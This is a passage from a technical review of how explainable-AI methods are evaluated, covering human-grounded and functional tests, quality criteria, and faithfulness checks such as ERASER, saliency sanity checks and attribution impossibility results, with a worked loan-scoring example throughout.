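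Miller bases the design on research into how experts decide. In a study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who did best quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it.

He keeps his earlier findings that good explanations are contrastive, selected, interactive and causal, but applies them to a different question. The doctor asks what is wrong with the patient, not why the program said "carcinoma". In the loan example, the bank's software could show an officer that the applicant's income and time in her job suggest she will repay, while the missed payment and her address count against it. The officer could then disregard the address. This helps the applicant less, because she still wants to know why the bank refused her and now has to ask the officer.

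Miller intends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, made by an accountable person who has time to think. He admits that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that weighing evidence will probably take more effort. The tool also doesn't determine how much each outcome matters to the people it affects.

### Tests of the proposal

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran the most favourable test so far. They measured evidence with a quantity called the weight of evidence:

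weight of evidence for h from fact x = log [ P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false) ]

Suppose 20% of the bank's past defaulters lived in District D, compared with 10% of those who repaid. The weight of the address as evidence for default is then log(0.2/0.1), or about 0.69. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it.

In the experiment, 302 members of the public judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence but not the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price levels. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a person states and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better.

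| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

People who saw evidence on every price made better judgements than either of the other groups and took no longer. But Le and colleagues had chosen houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that makes people less likely to follow the model. Compared with showing the prediction, showing the evidence cut agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points but raised disagreement with right ones by about 7. If those rates held for a more accurate model, the losses would outweigh the gains once it was right about 76% of the time. The evidence could also mislead people, as it did for one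 expensive house, where it strongly favoured a medium price and everyone chose medium.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from the approach. In this preregistered experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated how likely each of four strangers was to earn more than the median income. The group that could click buttons to see evidence for and against had the worst average Brier score, 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people without help and 0.173 for those who saw only a recommendation. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The differences were not statistically significant, and the scores were noisy because each person made only four judgements. Only 63% of the evidence group opened all of it, a problem Miller had feared.

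Neither experiment used professionals, but Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) did in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*. They gave 35 medical providers 12 simulated cases of badly injured children who might need a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The providers made more correct decisions when an AI gave them both a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than when they had no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. With the summary alone, their decisions were not significantly better than with no AI, nor significantly worse than with both. This is only a partial test of Miller's idea, because the providers did not choose hypotheses to examine and worked under time pressure.

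The latest test looked at how people decide as well as how often they are right. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They measured how much evidence people required before saying yes:

c = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is how often people say yes when the theme is there, the false alarm rate is how often they say yes when it isn't, and Z converts each rate to a position on the normal curve. Someone with 50% hits and 2% false alarms has a c of about 1. Someone with 69% hits and 7% false alarms is just as good at telling whether the theme is there, but says yes more readily, so their c is about 0.5.

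Overall accuracy was about the same in every group. Compared with having no AI, recommendations alone lowered the decision threshold, c, by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. People who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people working alone. They were also the slowest, taking 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

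Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias. An accuracy figure would not show this change, and adding an explanation to the recommendation did not prevent it. Whether it does harm depends on how serious each kind of error is. People working without AI were very reluctant to say yes. Someone screening for a dangerous but treatable disease might want them to say yes more often, but an investigator deciding whom to accuse would not.

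## Choosing the kind of test

Most of the experiments on Miller's proposal measured how well people made decisions. Such tests are slow and expensive, and a researcher who claims only to have made a formula shorter doesn't need one. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a procedure for matching the test to the claim, and researchers still use its vocabulary almost ten years later. The evaluator first asks whether anyone needs an explanation, then chooses among three levels of test.

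### Whether anyone needs an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt postal sorting and aircraft collision avoidance from the need for interpretability. Mistakes in collision avoidance can kill, but it is presumably exempt because long use has shown that it works. So high stakes alone don't create the need. Doshi-Velez and Kim attribute it to incompleteness, a gap in how people have stated the problem they want the system to solve.

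Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which people can measure. Engineers may be unsure where a missile is and still be able to calculate how unsure they are. Likewise, if few of the bank's past customers missed payments, the weight of −4 is only a rough estimate, but an analyst can calculate its margin of error and narrow it by collecting data on more loans. The district term is an example of incompleteness, because the algorithm's instructions don't cover whether an address may count against an applicant. More data would make the term's weight of −2 more precise but wouldn't answer that question, and nobody can object to the term until someone sees it.

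Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations in which such gaps arise:

- Scientific understanding. Researchers want knowledge from the model, and nobody can fully specify in advance what would count as having it.
- Safety. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, so no set of tests covers them all.
- Ethics. A lender may want a fair model but be unable to put its whole idea of fairness into code, or may have overlooked a bias.
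- Mismatched objectives. The system pursues a stand-in for the real goal, like a clinical program that controls cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment.
- Trade-offs. Two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, compete, and nobody knows exactly how much of one a gain in the other will cost.

When people can define what they want, they can often test for it directly. If the bank defined fairness only as equal approval rates in every district, it could compare those rates and would need no explanation. This reasoning fits people who check systems better than people affected by the systems' decisions. An American lender must give a refused applicant its reasons even if it has fully defined the lending problem.

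### Three levels of test

In an application-grounded test, the intended users do the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the explanation in front of them, or students use a homework-hint program and then sit an exam. This gives the strongest evidence, and it requires no theory of what makes an explanation good, because researchers directly measure the result people wanted. It also requires an agreed measure of success, careful design and experts' time. To save time, experts can do part of the task or a simpler version, as the 35 medical providers did with simulated cases. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that researchers should compare the software's explanations with explanations written by people, since the software's could be better than none and still worse than a colleague's. The main drawback is that the result is narrow, so success with injured children is little evidence that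 the explanations would help with loan decisions.

A human-grounded test uses a simplified task, usually with members of the public, who are cheaper and easier to recruit. It suits general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people can follow under time pressure. In forward simulation, participants use an explanation to predict the model's output. For example, they might see the bank's formula and an applicant who earns 40,000 euros, missed two payments, has one year in his job and lives outside District D. The right answer is that the model refuses him, whether or not he would have repaid, because 12 − 8 + 2 = 6. In counterfactual simulation, participants also see the output and say what would have to change to get a different one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, recommends two more tasks: finding the cause of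 a model's error and proposing a repair.

Before relying on such a test, researchers need to show that the simple task shares the important features of the real one. Testing students who have as much time as they like to predict the formula's outputs may reveal little about loan officers who have one minute per file.

The easiest human-grounded task, asking people which of several explanations is best, is also the easiest to misread. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey in which 148 people chose among explanations of how a neural network had recognised animals in photographs. Their choices correlated with the features they expected to matter, such as an elephant's trunk. They may therefore have been judging whether an explanation fitted their own idea of an elephant, while the network may have relied on other features.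 Even this simple survey needed a pilot, which showed that the methods' different graphics confused people, and a student had to redraw them all in one format.

A functionally grounded test involves no human participants. Researchers choose a proxy measure, such as the number of terms in a formula or the depth of a decision tree, and show that their method does better on it. This mostly takes computer time. The test can show that one method produces shorter formulas than another at the same accuracy, but this is evidence about understanding only if someone has already shown that people understand the shorter formulas better. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend this kind of test mainly for types of model that researchers have already tested on people. They also allow it when a method is too immature for a human study or when such a study would be unethical.

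### Why a proxy needs people behind it

Suppose the bank's analyst replaces income and missed payments with a single "behaviour index". The formula now has three terms instead of four, so it is more interpretable by a count of terms, but the applicant can no longer check it. Counts are also hard to compare across formats. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few stored examples, when one example can contain far more information than one feature.

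Showing people more of a model can also hinder them. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the standards institute NIST, describes an experiment in which people predicted a model's outputs better when they saw less of its workings, perhaps because the full version overloaded them. Optimising a proxy also worsens any mismatch between the proxy and what it stands for. RiskSLIM, an algorithm that searches for short scoring systems, will drop a term whenever the gain in brevity outweighs the loss of accuracy, even if nobody finds the result easier to read.

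Part of the confusion about proxies comes from a change in the meaning of "functionally grounded". *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) uses it for how well an explanation reflects the model, which is faithfulness. A proxy such as the number of terms in an explanation stands in for human understanding, so it needs evidence from people. Faithfulness is a relation between the explanation and the model, so researchers can test it by altering inputs or weights, without asking anybody. A good faithfulness score still doesn't show that the explanation helps anyone. The survey also warns against replacing participants with simulated users, which it says gives over-optimistic results.

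### A matrix of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a large table to find out which proxies suit which applications. Each row would be a real task, each column an explanation method, and each cell would record how well people did that task with that method. One cell might record how well doctors identified pneumonia patients under 30 using a decision tree fewer than four questions deep. Another row might cover a lawyer's search for discrimination in a set of loan cases.

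Filling every cell would take far too many experiments, since ten tasks and ten methods already make a hundred. But shops and film services face the same problem with ratings, and they predict the missing ones from a few hidden factors:

predicted performance = sum over factors of (the task's need for the factor × the method's supply of it)

Suppose there were two factors, brevity and coverage. A loan officer with a minute per file needs brevity at 0.9 and coverage at 0.1, while an auditor with a week needs brevity at 0.1 and coverage at 0.9. A short list of reasons provides 0.8 brevity and 0.2 coverage, and the full formula provides 0.3 brevity and 0.9 coverage. To get the prediction for the officer with the short list, we multiply each need by the amount the list provides and add the results, which gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

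| | Short list of reasons | Full formula |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer, one minute | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Auditor, one week | 0.26 | 0.84 |

In practice nobody would know the factors in advance. An algorithm would infer the numbers from the cells that researchers had filled in, and people would then have to work out what each factor meant.

Doshi-Velez and Kim guessed at some of the factors that affect interpretability. Scope matters because a refused applicant needs a local explanation, while someone looking for bias needs a global one. Time matters because a nurse at a bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may have days. Expertise matters because experts group details into larger units and may prefer a bigger model that confirms what they know. They also expected needs to vary with which part of the problem is incomplete and how incomplete it is. For the explanation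 itself, they listed the units it uses, how many there are, how it organises and combines them, and how it presents uncertainty. Researchers can test these guesses fairly cheaply by varying one factor at a time in human-grounded experiments.

No finished matrix has been found. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) still describes it as a proposal, and suggests asking users about the factors directly and designing algorithms to suit their answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* has a similar-looking table, with interpretability methods as rows and qualities such as stability and causal validity as columns, but its entries are recommendations about what to test rather than results. Without the matrix, an evaluator has little evidence that a method that worked for one task will work for another.

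### Which qualities to measure

The choice of level settles who takes part in a test, but not which quality of the explanation to measure. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, drew up a list of twelve, which they call the Co-12 properties. Applied to the bank's refusal letter, they become these questions:

| Property | Question about the letter |
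|---|---|
| Correctness | Is it true of the model? |
| Completeness | How much of what the model did does it cover? |
| Consistency | Would an applicant with identical figures get the same letter? |
| Continuity | Would an applicant with almost the same figures get a similar one? |
| Contrastivity | Does it explain why she was refused instead of approved? |
| Covariate complexity | Does it use factors that people understand? |
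| Compactness | Is it short enough? |
| Composition | Is the format clear and well organised? |
| Confidence | Does it say how certain the model or the explanation is? |
| Context | Is it relevant to what she needs? |
| Coherence | Does it fit what people already know and believe? |
| Controllability | Can she question or correct it? |

Nauta and colleagues insist on measuring correctness and coherence separately. One image classifier called a husky a wolf because it had learned to associate snow with wolves. An explanation that cites the snow is correct, even though it seems strange. Someone who only looks at a strange explanation can't tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault.

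They concentrate on tests that need no participants, even for properties that concern the user. To measure coherence, for instance, researchers may compare an explanation with one that experts would expect, or check whether different explanation methods agree. *EXCODER* (2026), which explains classifications of data recorded over time, checks for agreement. Agreement is weak evidence of coherence, because two methods can share a fault and their explanations may not make sense to a reader.

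Phillips and colleagues have only four principles, which apply to the whole system. The explanation principle requires the system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs. The meaningful principle requires the intended audience to be able to understand those explanations. Explanation accuracy requires them to correctly reflect how the system produced the output. Knowledge limits requires the system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough. The first principle sets no standard of quality, so a false or unreadable explanation would satisfy it. The second and third can conflict, since a brief explanation that everyone understands may leave out much of how the system produced the output.

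Knowledge limits have no real counterpart among Nauta's properties, and they matter for the loan model. Suppose all the customers in its training data were employees, and a self-employed baker applies. The formula gives her nothing for years in her present job, and the bank rejects her application. The bank could explain this in a letter that is correct, complete and easy to read, but it would still have used the model on someone it was not built for. The NIST report discusses ways to test the second and third principles but none for the knowledge limits principle, because there was little research on it in 2021.

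Nauta's list is more useful than the NIST principles for finding weaknesses in a particular letter, while the NIST principles are a reminder to check the system first. Neither sets a minimum acceptable score. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, reviewed fifteen surveys and found eleven measurable criteria, but no threshold for an acceptable result on any of them. An evaluator can therefore show that one explanation is better than another, but has to decide what is good enough for each use.

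### What researchers do in practice

Nauta and colleagues also examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. In a third of them, the only evidence was examples that looked convincing. 58% included a quantitative test and 22% included a user study. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the subject. Most of the papers with quantitative tests covered only one or two of the twelve properties, and they tested coherence more often than correctness.

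*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML that Rudin co-wrote, gives more recent figures. It argues that the field should put less effort into new methods and more into definitions and tests. Its figures come from a language model's answers to 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from the three main machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024.

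| What the researchers claimed | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| To propose a new method | 77% |
| To test faithfulness | 56% |
| To define their goal formally | 11% |
| To run a user study | 11% |

These figures are shares of claims, and the language model did not judge the quality of the work. The team checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22, but that sample is too small to tell whether the model errs in one answer in 20 or one in four. The team's detailed results also include a 2025 conference, which is outside their stated period.

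Nauta's team and Moshkovitz and colleagues looked at different conferences, so their counts don't show that user studies have halved. In smaller samples from a computer vision conference and a language conference in 2025, Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in about a fifth of papers. Not every paper needs a user study, either. They direct their criticism at methods meant to help people and exempt research that aims only to understand how models work, but their 617 papers include both kinds. Their figure for formal definitions is also hard to interpret, because they accept that a researcher can state a goal clearly without mathematics.

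Their second source is a survey of 34 people who had used explanation methods, 24 of them academics. They left out nine others who used only interpretable models, because those people did not have to check a separate explanation against a model. Fifteen of the 34 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Twelve had used a quantitative measure and four had run a user study. Eight had not checked correctness at all, and five of those expected it because the explanations matched what they already thought. Ease of use and popularity were more common reasons for choosing a method than rigorous research. Yet 26 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues treat that result with caution, because people who like explanations may be more likely to answer a survey about them, and earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic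 about tools they misunderstood. The sample is small, but it shows that users can be satisfied with untested explanations.

Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that existing methods are too flawed to build on. They reply that they want clear goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about current ones. The second is that quick, informal work helps practitioners sooner. They reply that it also wastes effort on dead ends. The third is that deep learning succeeded long before anyone had a theory of it, so explanation methods might too. They reply, in the paper's best argument, that deep learning researchers could see their progress because predictions kept getting more accurate, while explanation research has no comparable signal. Their reply about quick work is less convincing, because their own respondents mostly found the methods useful and nobody has measured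 how much effort the dead ends waste.

To reduce the number of human studies needed, they propose that researchers first show that an automatic measure predicts how well people do a specific task. Researchers could then use the measure in place of repeated human studies of that task. This applies Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition for proxies one task at a time. It seems more achievable than the full matrix, although it still requires at least one good human study per task.

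### Claims that a test could refute

No level of test will help if the claim is too vague to refute. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) requires claims about a model's workings to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some experiment could refute it, reproducible if other runs give the same result and it holds on different data, and predictive if we can use it to predict what the model will do in untested conditions.

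They illustrate this with a program that translates "the doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Suppose researchers find a unit in the network that produces the masculine form, and every doctor in their examples is a man. The unit might be responding to men, or it might be responding to doctors, which would be a bias. Both explanations fit all the examples, and researchers can only tell them apart by testing new sentences about women doctors or men in other jobs.

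Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against these standards and find that none clearly meets all three. Attention displays, which show the weights a language model gives to different words, fail all of them. Probing, which trains a small classifier to read information out of a network, does best, with a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two. The ratings are the team's own judgements, not measurements. For comparison, the statement "the formula takes two points from anyone in District D" easily meets all three standards, while "the model takes a holistic view of each applicant" meets none.

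### Three claims about the loan model

If the bank's analyst writes, "Our formula is simpler than our competitor's and just as accurate," a functionally grounded test is enough. The analyst can count the terms in both formulas and compare their errors on the same past loans. If "simpler" means "easier for customers to understand", there must already be evidence that customers understand shorter formulas of this type better, and both formulas must use inputs that customers recognise.

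The customer service department makes a different claim: "People who read our refusal letter know what would have got them the loan." That calls for a human-grounded test by counterfactual simulation. Members of the public would read the applicant's figures and the letter, then say which changes would have led to approval. The correct answers come from the formula. A clean payment record, a different address, one more year in the job or about 3,300 euros more income would each have been enough. A second group should do the task without the letter, since some people will guess that missed payments matter. The bank would also need reason to think that volunteers read the letter much as disappointed applicants do.

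The claim "Our explanations help loan officers catch wrongful refusals" is about the bank's own staff and their real work, so it needs an application-grounded test. Repayment records can't show which refusals were wrongful, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The bank could instead introduce realistic mistakes into some old applications, such as a payment wrongly recorded as missed, and mix them with correct files. One group of officers would review the files with the software's explanation, another with a colleague's written explanation, and a third with only the score. The bank would compare how many of the mistakes each group caught and how many sound refusals each overturned.

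## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

An explanation can convince people and still misdescribe the model. If the bank wrongly blamed the applicant's debts in its letter, most readers would probably believe it. Someone would have to check the letter against the formula to find the error.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should test an explanation's plausibility and faithfulness separately. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how closely it matches what determined the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads an explanation of a defendant's risk score and takes it to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since the judge would have no reason to look further.

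### Why asking people does not work

Jacovi and Goldberg say that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. People's ratings of explanations therefore measure plausibility. This argument is strongest for black boxes. The bank's analyst could judge whether the refusal letter is faithful, but only by consulting the formula.

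Comparing an explanation with the evidence that experts would cite has the same problem. No expert would have cited the snow that misled the husky classifier, but a faithful explanation of the classifier must include it. Even so, 15 of the 34 users of explanation methods whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed had checked their explanations against expert knowledge.

Measuring how well people perform with an explanation also fails to show whether the explanation is true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that explains a model's answers by highlighting parts of a text. The program highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would trust the answers that came with highlighted words and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with what the model used.

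### Comparing a stand-in with the model

Some explanations are themselves models, such as a short decision tree that imitates a neural network. We can run both on the same cases and count how often they agree:

fidelity = cases where the stand-in gives the model's output ÷ all cases tested

A stand-in can have high fidelity on average but low fidelity for one group of people. Suppose the bank explains its formula with a stand-in that leaves out the district term. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 live in District D, and for 30 of them the missing two points change the decision. The stand-in's fidelity is 97% overall but only 70% in District D.

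*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found such gaps in real data on income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups and was up to 21% below the average for disadvantaged groups. Training the stand-ins to treat the groups more evenly reduced the gaps in some cases but did not eliminate them.

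Fidelity also measures only how well a stand-in's outputs match the model's. The stand-in can reach the same decisions in a different way, as with the explanation that cited ethnicity and was right about 945 of 1,000 applicants. Stefanowski describes experiments by Guidotti in which explanation methods missed relevant features or gave them the wrong weights, and warns that high fidelity does not rule this out.

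### Removing what the explanation cites

Many explanations are lists of inputs, with a number for how much each one mattered. Methods that produce such lists are called feature attribution methods. The usual way to test a list is to remove the highest-ranked inputs and see whether the output changes.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that classify text, defined two measures of this kind:

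comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here x is the whole input, r is the part the explanation cites, and m is the probability the model gives to its original answer. High comprehensiveness means the model relied on the cited words. Sufficiency close to zero means those words were enough by themselves, so a low score is good.

For the loan model, we can use the score instead of a probability. A low score leads to refusal, so both measures become the number of points by which the score rises above the applicant's 7. We remove a fact by replacing it with the matching fact about a reference applicant, who scores 13. The reference applicant has the same income and two years in the job, but no missed payments, no debts and an address outside District D.

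| Reason cited | Score with it removed | Comprehensiveness | Score with only it kept | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 11 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| District | 9 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Existing debt | 7 | 0 | 13 | 6 |
| Missed payment and district | 13 | 6 | 7 | 0 |

The missed payment and the district each pass the removal test because removing either one reverses the decision. Debt fails because removing it does not. A letter that cites only the missed payment is therefore correct but omits the district, which was also decisive. Applying the removal test to the missed payment alone would not reveal this omission. The sufficiency test does, because an applicant with a missed payment and nothing else against her would score 9 and be approved. Only an explanation that cites both the missed payment and the district passes both tests.

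A stricter version of the tests counts only changes in the decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses this version for language models. Such a test can miss real contributions. The applicant who scores 5, with only one year in the job, would fail even without the two-point deduction for his district, so a count of reversed decisions would leave out the district's effect on his score.

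Removing enough words from any text will change a model's answer, so the test needs a baseline. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn, average the results, and do the same with words ranked at random. On film reviews, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's probability for its original answer by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.06 for random words.

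In the same experiment, the model's attention weights matched the passages that people had marked as evidence better than LIME did (0.42 against 0.28, where 1 is perfect), but removing the words with the most attention lowered the probability by only 0.13. Someone who chose the more plausible explanation would therefore have picked the less faithful one. Researchers had often described attention as inherently interpretable, and Jacovi and Goldberg use attention as an example to argue that claims of inherent interpretability need the same tests as any other explanation.

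### What to put in place of a removed feature

Removing a missed payment is easy, because most applicants have none. It is less clear what removing someone's income means. Setting it to zero creates an applicant who has held a job for two years without pay, and the bank probably had no past customers like that. The formula still gives a predictable answer, but a neural network might not. If the network's output changes, the cause could be the missing information or the unusual input.

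The choice of replacement can also change which input matters most, even though both of the resulting rankings are true of the formula. If we set each of the applicant's inputs to zero in turn, income matters most, because it adds 9 points and the missed payment subtracts only 4. If we instead change each input by one unit, the missed payment matters most, because its weight is 4 and income's is 3.

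Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that, for linear models, replacing features with zeros favours methods that multiply each weight by the input's value, while adding random noise favours methods that report the weights alone. They also tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs. They replaced pixels in the order of importance each method gave them, starting with the most important, and measured how quickly the classifier's score fell. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement used, such as black, an average colour or noise, so a researcher could choose one that made a favoured method look best.

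The reverse test, which starts from a blank image and restores the most important pixels first, gave more stable rankings. Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because methods got 80% of their score from images very unlike the training data. None of the existing replacements for removed pixels that they tried both removed information well and kept the images similar to the training data. They designed a new replacement for each model, which improved the trade-off.

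Sufficiency has the same weakness. If the reference applicant had one year in the job instead of two, keeping only the missed payment would give 9 − 4 + 2 = 7, a refusal. The letter that failed the sufficiency test would now pass, although neither the formula nor the letter had changed.

One remedy is to retrain the model without the cited features, so that inputs without them are no longer unusual. But this tests a new model, and people who have bought a system often cannot retrain it. Madsen and colleagues avoided the problem in Steerling-8B by training it on text with gaps from the start, but this is not possible for a model that someone else has already trained.

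### Randomising the model

If an explanation describes what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after:

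similarity = rank correlation between the trained network's map and the randomised network's map

A method fails if the similarity stays high. A second test used a new network, trained on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it cannot be showing how images relate to their correct labels.

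The simplest method they tested was the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. It passed, as did GradCAM, which applies the same idea to a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation, which ignores negative values as it works back through the network, failed. Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM, also failed. The maps from both failed methods barely changed even when every weight was random.

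Integrated Gradients adds up gradients between a reference image and the real one. With several layers randomised, people could still make out the bird in its maps, because the method multiplies gradients by the input and the bird's outline therefore appears regardless of what the network has learned. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, were scrambled almost as soon as the randomisation began.

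Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any classifier. Its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps. A map that outlines a bird may therefore reflect only the edges in the photograph and provide no information about the network.

The bank could run the same check on its letters. If its software picked the worst-looking entry in each applicant's file without using the formula, it would give the missed payment as the reason whatever the weights were. The software would therefore fail the check, even though its letter to this applicant happens to be true. But software can also pass the check and give false explanations. Software that reported every weight with the wrong sign would pass, because its output would change with the weights.

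Passing a randomisation test shows only that an explanation depends on the model's weights, but researchers sometimes conclude more from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps from its image classifier changed a great deal under randomisation, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

### When methods disagree

Different explanation methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had encountered such conflicts. One recalled a loan refusal where, according to one explanation, a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal, while according to another it made refusal less likely.

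Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' complaints into six measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = features in both top-k lists ÷ k

where k is the length of the lists. Stricter versions also require the features to have the same position, the same sign or both.

The study compared six methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP. SHAP divides the difference between a model's output and its average output among the inputs. To calculate each input's share, it averages the effect of adding that input over the different orders in which the inputs could be added. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored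 whole regions (rank correlation 0.90), but Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of the gradient had almost no correlation when they scored single pixels (0.001).

In an online study, Krishna and colleagues asked people who work with explanation methods which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

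Two explanations can disagree and both be true of the model. The two rankings of the loan applicant's inputs, one led by income and the other by the missed payment, have a feature agreement of 0 for k = 1, yet both are true of the formula. They answer different questions, and the applicant needs to know which one the bank has answered. The disagreement between the two explanations of the bankruptcy is harder to justify if both are meant to answer the same question, whether the bankruptcy made refusal more likely.

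### What attribution cannot show

Some attribution methods have a mathematical property that looks like a guarantee of faithfulness. A method is complete if its numbers always add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output:

sum of attributions = f(x) − average of f over the reference cases

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete, meaning that their attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. Researchers sometimes use this sum as a test, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that complete methods pass it trivially. The test is also weak because false explanations can pass it. The applicant scores 6 points less than the reference applicant, so an explanation that attributed all 6 points to her applying on a Friday would pass even if the model did not use the day.

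In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that completeness can prevent an attribution method from answering simple questions about a model. Suppose two networks score applicants on income alone, and both give 9 points for 30,000 euros and 15 points for 50,000. The first network's score rises steadily between those incomes, while the second's falls by one point between 30,000 and 32,000 euros and then climbs. For an applicant who earns 30,000 euros, with 50,000 as the reference income, a complete method must attribute 9 − 15 = −6 to income in both networks. So you can't tell from the −6 whether a raise of 1,000 euros would increase her score, as in the first network, or lower it, as in the second.

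The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It covers methods that are complete and also linear, meaning that when a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each attribution depends only on that input's own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet this condition too. Suppose someone uses such a method to decide between two claims about how the model behaves near a particular case, for instance that the output rises or falls with income. Then

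specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the chances of being right when the first claim is true and when the second is, each taken for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so the method guarantees nothing better than guessing.

The result requires a flexible class of models, such as neural networks of reasonable size, and reference cases that are some distance from the case being explained. It does not apply to the bank's formula, because these methods recover linear models exactly. It also does not settle whether SHAP is useful for other purposes, such as dividing a score difference among its sources.

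In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg had already criticized the habit of proving methods unfaithful by counterexample. They argued that every explanation simplifies, so every method will fail somewhere, and that it would be more useful to know for which models, tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough. That is a fair objection to relying on worst cases alone, but Bilodeau and colleagues also tested methods on networks they trained on eight ordinary datasets. They checked how well each method identified whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including the gradient and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

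They propose testing the model directly. To find out whether a raise would help, the bank can change the income and run the model again. This takes many runs when many inputs may interact. In their example, detecting whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs for a success rate above 90%, even assuming that its output cannot change too steeply. A few runs may be enough to answer a single question about one applicant.

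### Recent results

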